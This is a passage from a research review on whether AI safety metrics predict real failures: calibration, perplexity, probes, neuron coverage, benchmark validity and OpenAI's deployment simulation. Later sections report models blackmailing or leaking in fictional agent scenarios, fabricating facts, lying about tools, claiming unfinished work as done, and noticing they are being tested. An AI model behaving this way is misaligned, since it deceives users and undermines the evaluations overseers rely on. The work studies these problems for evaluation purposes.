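Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset they calculated the rank correlation between the models' estimated scores and their true accuracy. The table gives results for the two methods above and for a third, stability, which checks whether a model's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly:

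| Shifted data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos with artificial corruption (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Newly collected photos (ImageNet-V2) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Objects from unusual angles (ObjectNet) | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Wildlife, new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Wildlife, new cameras (TerraInc) | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
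| Tissue images, new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

With an effectiveness threshold of 0.7, nine of the ten methods worked on the corrupted photos and none worked on either wildlife dataset. On the X-rays, agreement and stability tended to rank the models in the wrong order.

Yu and colleagues suspect that models are too confident about certain groups. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, most blond people in the training data are women, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond. To test whether small groups are difficult in general, they divided another dataset into ordinary categories without a strong shortcut such as gender in CelebA. Five methods had average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 on that dataset, which suggests that the shortcut is the main cause.

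The negative coefficients for X-rays are less certain than they would be with 30 independent models, because the 30 models used form six groups of five, and the models within a group differ only in their random seed. The high coefficients also describe only how the models rank, whereas an acceptance criterion requires accurate estimates.

### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

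$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *n* is the total. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two with AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Ties count as half, so this classifier's AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If the classifier instead gave 60% confidence to every right answer and 55% to every wrong one, its AUROC would be the maximum of 1, but its calibration would be poor. A monitor that flags doubtful answers needs a high AUROC, while estimating a failure rate from average confidence requires good calibration.

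In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) asked factual questions of the language model that Apple ships on its devices. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but the calibration error of 70 percentage points implies that it was right only about 29% of the time. Its confidence also didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. Three other small models were hardly better, at 0.47 to 0.52. These figures are for confidence stated in words. The Apple model's internal probabilities might be more informative, but Apple's interface doesn't reveal them.

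Other visible features of the answers, such as length and hedging, helped little. A classifier that used 15 visible features, including the stated confidence, to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones reached an AUROC of only 0.55. Asking the same question five times and checking whether the answers matched worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on factual questions and 0.79 on school mathematics. When the system withheld answers that disagreed, accuracy rose from 43% to 83% on the questions it still answered. This method takes several times as much computing, leaves more questions unanswered, and cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

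### Perplexity

Developers of language models often compare versions by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct text. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) examined how well perplexity tracks accuracy. They trained a small model to say whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across the copies, so lower perplexity went with higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

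Confidence explains how this can happen. If a model chooses between two answers, is right with frequency *a*, and always gives its chosen answer probability *c*, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A developer who chooses between models by perplexity can pick the less accurate one. A model that is right 70% of the time with 70% confidence has an average log loss of 0.61, while one that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence has a log loss of 0.93. The second model's log loss, and therefore its perplexity, is worse because each confident mistake adds a large penalty.

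Averaging over long texts can also hide errors. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a model from a broad class of Transformers can confidently copy arbitrarily long stretches of some string, there must be other strings that it copies incorrectly, even though its perplexity on them is almost the same. The strings can differ in a single bit, and one mistake among thousands of bits barely affects the average.

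The reversal shows that a correlation of −0.94 on familiar data can change sign on harder inputs. It comes from copies of one small model on one artificial task, so it doesn't show how often developers of large models would be misled by relying on perplexity.

### Sharpness and other generalisation measures

Generalisation measures are meant to predict how much worse a model will do on new data than in training, before it is tested on any. Sharpness, one of the most studied, is how much a model's training loss, a measure of error, increases when researchers slightly change its weights. The intuition is that a model that tolerates small changes to its weights will also tolerate small changes in its data.

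Early studies on small image datasets found good correlations between sharpness and generalization. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested this on newer and larger models. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. In several experiments, sharper models consistently made fewer errors on shifted data, although flatter models were expected to do better. Sharpness mostly tracked training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. A higher learning rate can raise or lower the error depending on the setup, so this confounder can make the correlation between sharpness and error positive or negative.

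Later proposals have not settled the question. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that a new version of sharpness correlates strongly with the gap between training and test loss on ordinary test data. But this version has an adjustable parameter, and the paper reports results for whichever value gave the highest correlation, which tends to inflate the results.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, compared how well many measures predict the gap between a model's training accuracy and its accuracy on artificially corrupted images. Sharpness and measures of how strongly the model's loss reacts to changes in the input were among the better individual predictors, but the ranking varied with the network architecture and the type of corruption. A smaller gap also doesn't always mean fewer errors. A model with 70% accuracy in training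 and 65% on corrupted images has a smaller gap than one with 99% and 85%, but makes more than twice as many errors on the corrupted images. These results don't support using sharpness to predict failures under natural shifts, such as a move to a new city.

### Robustness

Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to tiny input changes chosen to make it fail. Ho and colleagues tested two measures that other researchers had designed to find adversarially robust architectures. The measures' rank correlations with accuracy on shifted data were 0.30 and 0.08. Parameter count did better, with a correlation of 0.36, which means it ranks about 68% of model pairs correctly. An indicator that rises with model size should therefore predict better than parameter count before it is treated as evidence of anything beyond size. General capability raises a similar problem for safety scores. Both robustness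 measures are calculated before or at the very start of training, so their weak correlations are little evidence about whether a finished model's measured robustness predicts its accuracy on shifted data.

The stability column in the ODP-Bench table gives more direct evidence, though for ordinary image changes rather than adversarial ones. Stability ranked models well on artificial corruption and some natural shifts, but its correlations were negative for the new hospital and the X-rays. A detector that has learned a shortcut, such as looking for the stripes of a crossing, can be very stable because a small change in brightness doesn't remove the stripes.

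Within a single model, sensitivity to small changes can still help find difficult inputs. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. After training, the same small change altered the model's answer much more often for training images that broke this pattern. Giving such images more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels.

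On the same dataset, ODP-Bench found a rank correlation of −0.19 between stability and accuracy across 30 models, which is compatible with no link. The two studies changed the images in different ways and tested different sets of images, so their results are not directly comparable. But the results fit the earlier point that an indicator can reveal where one model is weak without showing which of two models is safer.

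### Probes

A neural network's activations, the numbers that its neurons produce for an input, may contain signs of failure that don't appear in its stated confidence. A probe is a small model that learns to predict something from the activations, such as whether the network will fail at its current task. To train one, developers record the activations during many trials and label which trials failed.

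*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to predict failures in robots controlled by models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each step, the probe combines 6,144 numbers summarising the activations in one layer with those from earlier steps and calculates a failure score. The first score above a threshold triggers an alarm. The researchers trained the probe only on the part of each failed trial before the mistake became apparent, so that it would learn the signs of a coming failure rather than those of one that had already happened, such as a dropped bowl.

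They chose the threshold on a separate set of calibration trials. The method searches for one that, with at least 90% confidence, raises a false alarm in no more than a set share of successful trials and detects at least a set share of failures by the time they happen. If it finds none, it does not certify the probe. The guarantee assumes that new trials are statistically similar to the calibration trials, so it covers further attempts at familiar tasks but not new tasks.

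The researchers tested this in 14 simulated runs, each with a different division of the data or a different random seed, and at several target levels. The table gives the share of certified runs in which each target held, with ranges across the target levels:

| | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm target | 100% | 40–86% |
| Early-detection target | 100% | 57–90% |

For new tasks, these frequencies were observed but are not guaranteed. The 100% excludes the runs that the method refused to certify, which were four to seven of the 14 at each level. An older method that always returns a threshold met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new ones. The new method may have done better partly because it could leave out the hardest runs. A refusal is still useful to a safety engineer, who learns before deployment that the probe cannot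 meet the requirement.

Detection also got worse on new tasks. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, the probe caught 68% of failures in time on familiar simulated tasks, but 39% when the task required a new skill. On a real robot, it caught 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on a new one. Random alarms would catch about 20%. A simpler monitor, which compared activations with those from earlier failures and successes, caught 71% on the familiar simulated tasks but only 16% when the task required a new skill. All these figures depend on failure times that Google's Gemini model labelled from video, so labelling errors could affect them.

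How often an alarm is right also depends on how often the robot fails. If π is the share of trials that fail, β the share of failures detected and α the share of successful trials with a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

Suppose a probe flags 60% of the trials in which a robot fails (β) and 15% of those in which it succeeds (α). If the robot fails in 40% of its trials, 73% of the probe's alarms are correct. If the robot fails in only 1% of trials, about one alarm in 26 is correct. A probe that works well on an unreliable research robot could therefore stop a reliable one unnecessarily many times for each failure it prevents.

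## Do test coverage and safety benchmark scores track safety failures?

Burton's proposal also covers measurable properties of the safety evidence itself. A team testing a pedestrian detector can report how much of the network its tests exercised, and a chatbot developer can report a safety benchmark score. Either number could be one of the results on the left side of Burton's inductive step, but only if it is linked to failures.

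### Neuron coverage

Software testers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. A test cannot reveal a bug in a line that never runs, so low coverage is a clear warning. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because almost all of its code runs for every input and what it has learned is in its weights. Researchers therefore chose to measure coverage of the network's neurons, which some tests exercise and others don't.

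Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, counts a neuron as covered if at least one test input raises its output above a threshold *t*:

$$NC(T,t)=\frac{\lvert\{\,n : f(n,x)>t \text{ for some } x\in T\,\}\rvert}{\lvert N\rvert}$$

T is the set of test inputs, N is the set of neurons, and f(n, x) is the output of neuron *n* for input *x*. If 640 of 1,000 neurons exceed the threshold at least once, coverage is 64%.

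Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, define several finer variants:

- *k*-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's outputs during training into *k* equal sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach.
- Boundary coverage counts how often the tests push neurons above or below that range. Strong activation coverage counts only the upper side.
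- Top-*k* coverage counts the neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test.

Neuron coverage can depend more on the choice of threshold than on the choice of tests. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) reports that a person detector's coverage on ordinary test images was 65% with a threshold of 0.25, 56% with 0.5 and less than 3% with 0.75. On artificially corrupted images, coverage with a threshold of 0.25 was almost the same (64%), although the detector's average precision fell from 43% to 25%.

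### Coverage and model quality

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran the largest early study, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each on three kinds of adversarial image, for a total of 100 models. They calculated rank correlations between eight coverage criteria and two kinds of robustness measure. Neuron coverage correlated at −0.16 to −0.29 with the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an attacker must change an image to fool the network, so models with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. When coverage rose after retraining, robustness generally did not improve.

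In these correlations, differences in coverage reflect how readily each model's neurons fire, because Dong, Liu and colleagues ran the same test images through every model on a dataset. A tester would instead ask whether, for a single model, a test set with higher coverage reveals more failures. Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zenan Li and others tested this and found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural images in it that the network misclassified.

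Yang and colleagues repeated and extended a 2020 experiment on whether coverage helps to improve a model. They randomly altered training images, for example by rotating or blurring them, and kept the misclassified ones that activated new neurons. As they added more of these images to the training data, coverage rose but the retrained models did not steadily improve. They also retrained models on misclassified images that activated no new neurons. The two sets of models did not differ significantly on any of 11 quality measures, with p-values from 0.08 to 0.49. The lowest p-values leave room for a modest difference, but nothing suggests a large one.

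The result was similar for the detection of people in crowds. Pavlitskaya and colleagues collected altered images on which their detector did much worse than on the originals, and retrained it on them. For some versions they also required that the altered image raise coverage. The table shows how much average precision improved, relative to the original detector, after retraining on naturally altered images:

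| Test images | Coverage required | Coverage not required |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |

Retraining helped a great deal, but the coverage requirement added no visible benefit. Detectors trained without the requirement did slightly better, but only two of the ten detectors behind the table were trained that way, so the differences could be due to chance.

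### The defence of finer criteria

Plain neuron coverage may be too crude, since a small number of inputs can activate most neurons, but finer measures also performed poorly in the 2019 study. Dong, Liu and colleagues suggest that the criteria may be too weak to separate robust models from fragile ones. The 2019 study included the finer variants meant to solve this problem, as well as surprise adequacy, which compares whole patterns of activation with those from training. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, multisection coverage, top-*k* coverage and the likelihood-based version of surprise adequacy also correlated negatively with the CLEVER score. Only strong activation coverage correlated positively, and the correlation was weak. In the person detector, neither boundary coverage nor strong activation coverage helped.

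A better argument for coverage-guided testing is that it finds failures that gradient attacks can miss. Yang and colleagues compared it with these attacks, which use the network's gradients to find the most damaging pixel changes. The attacks caused far more errors, but training a model to resist them did not repair the failures that coverage-guided testing had found, and even lowered accuracy on those images. However, the failures found by coverage-guided testing come from random changes to images, and the study gives no sign that selecting images by coverage made those failures more useful.

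A new coverage criterion can support a statistical safety argument only if there is evidence that test sets with higher coverage find more failures than *equally large* test sets with lower coverage. Size is a confounder because larger test sets tend to have higher coverage and also find more failures. Yang and colleagues note that even for ordinary software, experiments have cast doubt on whether code coverage indicates how effective a test set is.

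Coverage of named conditions in the operating domain is easier to defend than neuron coverage. Studies have linked distance and occlusion to missed pedestrians, so a team that has never tested its detector on partly hidden people has an identifiable gap in its testing. Nobody has shown that a neuron the tests never activated is a comparable gap.

### Safety scores and general capability

The usual evidence for a language model's safety is its score on a safety benchmark. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether such scores measure anything other than general capability.

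They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of these results on which the models differed most. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. Finally, they calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, arranged so that higher always means safer:

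| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with capability at least as strongly as a typical capability test does. "Safetywashing" is the paper's term for presenting such capability gains as progress on safety.

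How closely a safety score tracks accuracy can depend as much on the metric as on the topic. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways on the same questions. Calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, but the correlation was 0.96 for the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. Two perfectly calibrated models can have different Brier scores solely because one is more accurate. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time has a Brier score of 0.09, while one that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time has a score of 0.21 (lower is better).

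A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since more capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But if its score mostly repeats the result of a capability test, it adds little to an assurance case, and capability might explain any link between the score and failures. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety either, since random scores would also have a low correlation. Discrim-Eval's correlation may not even be low, because with 26 models its 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.64, even if the models are treated as independent.

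### Later tests

On several newer benchmarks, safety is only weakly related to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how prone models are to unsafe behaviour when they act as agents, and reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores 15 models on human-rights scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety.

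These results are consistent with the 2024 analysis, which found its highest correlations on tests of knowledge and negative ones on tests of behaviour. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction may matter, but warn against assuming it holds for a benchmark that nobody has checked.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that such correlations can be unstable. They ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks for agents and compared the results with other tests. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety). When the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16. Scores on two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 among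 18 models. In a quarter of random draws of seven models from those 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction.

One of the four, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches every unsafe record. If π is the share of unsafe records, its score is

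$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With π at 52.7%, this comes to 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The benchmarks also rank models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, it correctly identified 4% of the harmless records, the lowest share of the 18. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the skill to complete the task. Improving such a model's general skills could make it more dangerous even if it became no more willing to help with harmful tasks.

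The strongest link Wang and colleagues found was between AgentHarm and a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. After they adjusted for knowledge, the correlation was 0.72, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so this is decent evidence that they measure the same tendency. The link does not extend to other kinds of failure, since AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

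### Prompts and scorers

A safety benchmark consists of a set of prompts and a scorer, usually another language model instructed to judge the answers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) varied the prompts and scorers independently. They took five benchmarks based on the usage policies of major AI companies and graded the answers to each set of prompts with all five scorers, which makes 25 combinations. The 13 open models were four standard chat models, three modified to stop refusing, and six fine-tuned versions, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded that same answer, so any difference between scorers comes from the grading.

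The differences could be enormous. Here is the share of answers to one benchmark's prompts, ForbiddenQuestions, that each scorer called unsafe:

| Scorer | Called unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions (its own) | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The benchmark's own scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's counts an answer as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details. The same model answers would fail an acceptance criterion of "no more than 20% unsafe answers" under the first scorer and pass it under the second.

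Changing the scorer typically shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviation 0.155 versus 0.099). But this held for only eight of the 13 models (p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The unsafe rates from JailbreakBench's scorer varied least across sets of prompts, perhaps partly because it flags few answers, which keeps its rates low and leaves them little room to vary.

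Scorers that differed only in strictness would rank the models in the same order. The scorers mostly agreed on which models were safest and least safe. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the models modified to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. The scorers agreed much less on the order of the models in between, and one finance model's rank varied across nine positions. Developers and buyers are more likely to need a benchmark for these middle-ranked models than for a model modified to stop refusing.

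### The multitrait-multimethod test

Benchmarks often report separate scores for fraud, privacy, hate and other harms. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, in this case a particular harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked it with a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959.

Suppose two benchmarks each rank the same models on privacy and on fraud. If the privacy scores measure privacy, the first benchmark's privacy ranking should resemble the second's, which measures the same harm by a different method (the convergent correlation). It should be less similar to the first benchmark's fraud ranking, which measures a different harm by the same method (the discriminant correlation). If the discriminant correlation is higher, the privacy scores depend more on how the benchmark tests models, or on how readily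 the models refuse in general, than on privacy.

The ten categories gave these average rank correlations:

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmark | Different harm, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
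| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four categories pass. With 13 models, the small margins in the first seven rows could easily be chance, so passing or failing there means little. In most of those rows, both correlations are around 0.8. The benchmarks agree quite well about which models are safer, but can't separate one harm from another. The three models modified to stop refusing may contribute to this, because a model that answers everything will score badly in every category.

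The last three rows show a clearer failure. Two benchmarks that both report a privacy score can rank the models quite differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scorers disagreed most about borderline answers, such as a refusal followed by an explanation, or a general account of how data breaches expose private information. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and they matched categories by name, so the benchmarks may also define "privacy" differently. A claim that a chatbot rarely violates privacy would need more support than one benchmark's privacy score.

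### Reliability across benchmarks and judges

Many developers would like to combine several benchmarks into one safety score. Generalisability theory, which comes from educational testing, asks how far such a score would hold up if the tester had drawn other tests or conditions of the same kind. In its basic form, the generalisability coefficient is

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

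The numerator is the variance due to consistent differences between models. The error term includes variance from different models doing well on different benchmarks. A value of 1 means that the combined score ranks models consistently, and 0 means that the ranking depends only on which tests were chosen.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) estimated G from 60,112 graded answers by six leading models. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a task among several copies of it. G was 0.251, but the 95% interval ran from 0.000 to 0.879, so the combined score could be worthless or quite reliable. The large number of answers does little to narrow this interval, because G depends on differences between models and there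 were only six. If G is 0.251, noise alone would reduce a perfect correlation between the combined score and failures to about 0.5.

The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, while the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. This understates the effect of scaffolds on individual models, because opposite changes cancel out on average. On the sycophancy test, a scaffold that splits up the question made Claude Opus 4.6 look 16.8 percentage points less safe and Llama 4 look 18.8 points safer. The scaffold removed the multiple-choice options from most of the sub-questions. Changing the same sycophancy questions from multiple choice to open-ended raised the share of safe answers by 19.6 points. The two formats also use different scoring methods, so Gringras attributes this gap to the measurement and not to the models.

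Judges add another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge 141 answers to demonstration prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Messing then divided the variance of the overall safety score into its sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
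|---|---|
| Differences in the judges' overall strictness | 43.8% |
| Differences between answers in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular answers | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |

The three sources that involve judges account for 73%. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", so most of the disagreement concerned a few borderline answers. The percentages apply to these three judges and this small sample. MLCommons has since replaced the group of judges in AILuminate's first version with its own evaluator.

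Testing more prompts doesn't remove the error caused by differences between judges. Suppose 6% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe and a benchmark tests 1,000 independent prompts. The standard error, as usually calculated, is 0.75 percentage points. If judges' average ratings also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the real standard error with one judge is about 2.1 points. Ten times as many prompts would reduce the usual figure to 0.24 points but the real one only to 2.0. In Messing's data, using three judges and three versions of the instructions cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

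Averaging over judges makes a score more repeatable but can't correct mistakes that all the judges share. Messing treats whether the score is correct as a separate question of validity that requires outside evidence.

### What benchmarks leave out, and why developers keep them

Yu and colleagues, whose review of 210 safety benchmarks supplied the refusal rates discussed earlier, found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for risks that their developers already knew and defined, often with fixed prompts. Only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. About 68% use only single exchanges, and 34% state which risks they leave out. Only 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

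Yu and colleagues describe a chain of proxies. Developers turn an idea such as "toxicity" into a set of prompts, a model's answers to those prompts stand in for its behaviour in use, and a scorer turns the answers into a number. Each step can weaken the score's connection to harm. Halving a toxicity score, for example, may not halve the harm to users, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to harm.

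Benchmark developers know about many of these problems. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers, who still saw benchmarks as a way to measure progress and compare models across companies. One also valued benchmarks as a way of holding AI developers accountable that those developers don't control. These uses are reasonable and, unlike an assurance case, most of them don't require a failure rate.

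The interviewees who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on internal tests, deliberate attempts to provoke failures, logs of real use and user feedback. Five people, recruited largely through the researchers' contacts, can't represent the field, but their practice fits the evidence on scorers and categories.

Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. The others cited cost, a lack of new data, or not knowing whether anyone used their work. Benchmark developers therefore seldom see the failures that a score is supposed to track, and companies with logs of those failures seldom publish them. Li and colleagues propose that standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collect feedback from companies and pass it on to benchmark developers.

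## Can tests before release predict failure rates in use?

To check whether a safety test predicts failures, someone has to run it before release and then count failures in real use. The test also has to resemble real use, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

OpenAI used a method it calls deployment simulation to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real conversations (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

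### How deployment simulation works

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. The researchers then freeze the forecasts and the grading instructions.
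5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real replies from GPT-5.4.

Because the sample is random, common requests carry more weight than rare ones, as they do in the operational profile. A benchmark of hand-picked prompts does not weight requests this way.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 that reason before answering. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

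The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and 5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts the day before they first looked at the real rates. They therefore made the new forecasts without knowing the real rates, but not entirely before release.

### Direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of OpenAI evaluations built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These evaluations cover nine kinds of forbidden content, so the three releases give 27 changes to predict. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts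 did so in seven (54%).

The two methods are closer than this comparison makes them look. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any test prompt, so the evaluation predicted no direction. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right nine times out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the results for all 27 changes matter too. Across those, deployment simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

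Deployment simulation also tended to underestimate large changes. In 10 of the 12 cases where it got the direction right, the real change was larger than predicted. For example, hateful content became 3.3 times as common between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the simulation predicted a factor of 1.7. Some of this underestimation is expected, because these cases were selected for their large real changes.

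### The correlation of 0.91

Across 60 pairs (20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases), the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. Fabricated facts appeared in 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, while remarks in its reasoning that it was being tested appeared in only two. Any forecast that ranks fabricated facts near the top and remarks about testing near the bottom will correlate well with the real rates.

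The old model's rates predict the new model's rates almost as well as the simulation does. By a rough calculation from the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the real rates is 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

For a release decision, correlating the predicted *changes* with the real ones is more informative, because it removes the differences between common and rare misbehaviour. For the 27 changes in forbidden content, the correlation is about 0.6, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 0.8 if we treat the changes as independent. The predicted changes therefore explain about 36% of the variation in the real ones. This is the closest figure here to a trial-level association, though small counts for the rarest misbehaviour probably lower the correlation somewhat.

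The correlation of 0.91 would be the same if every forecast were ten times too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a much smaller median error, a factor of 1.5, although the largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

### Against a forecast of no change

Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues predicted that deployment simulation would beat a forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by log loss, the measure behind perplexity, which is lowest when the forecast equals the real rate. Here are some of the rates, per 100,000 replies:

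| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
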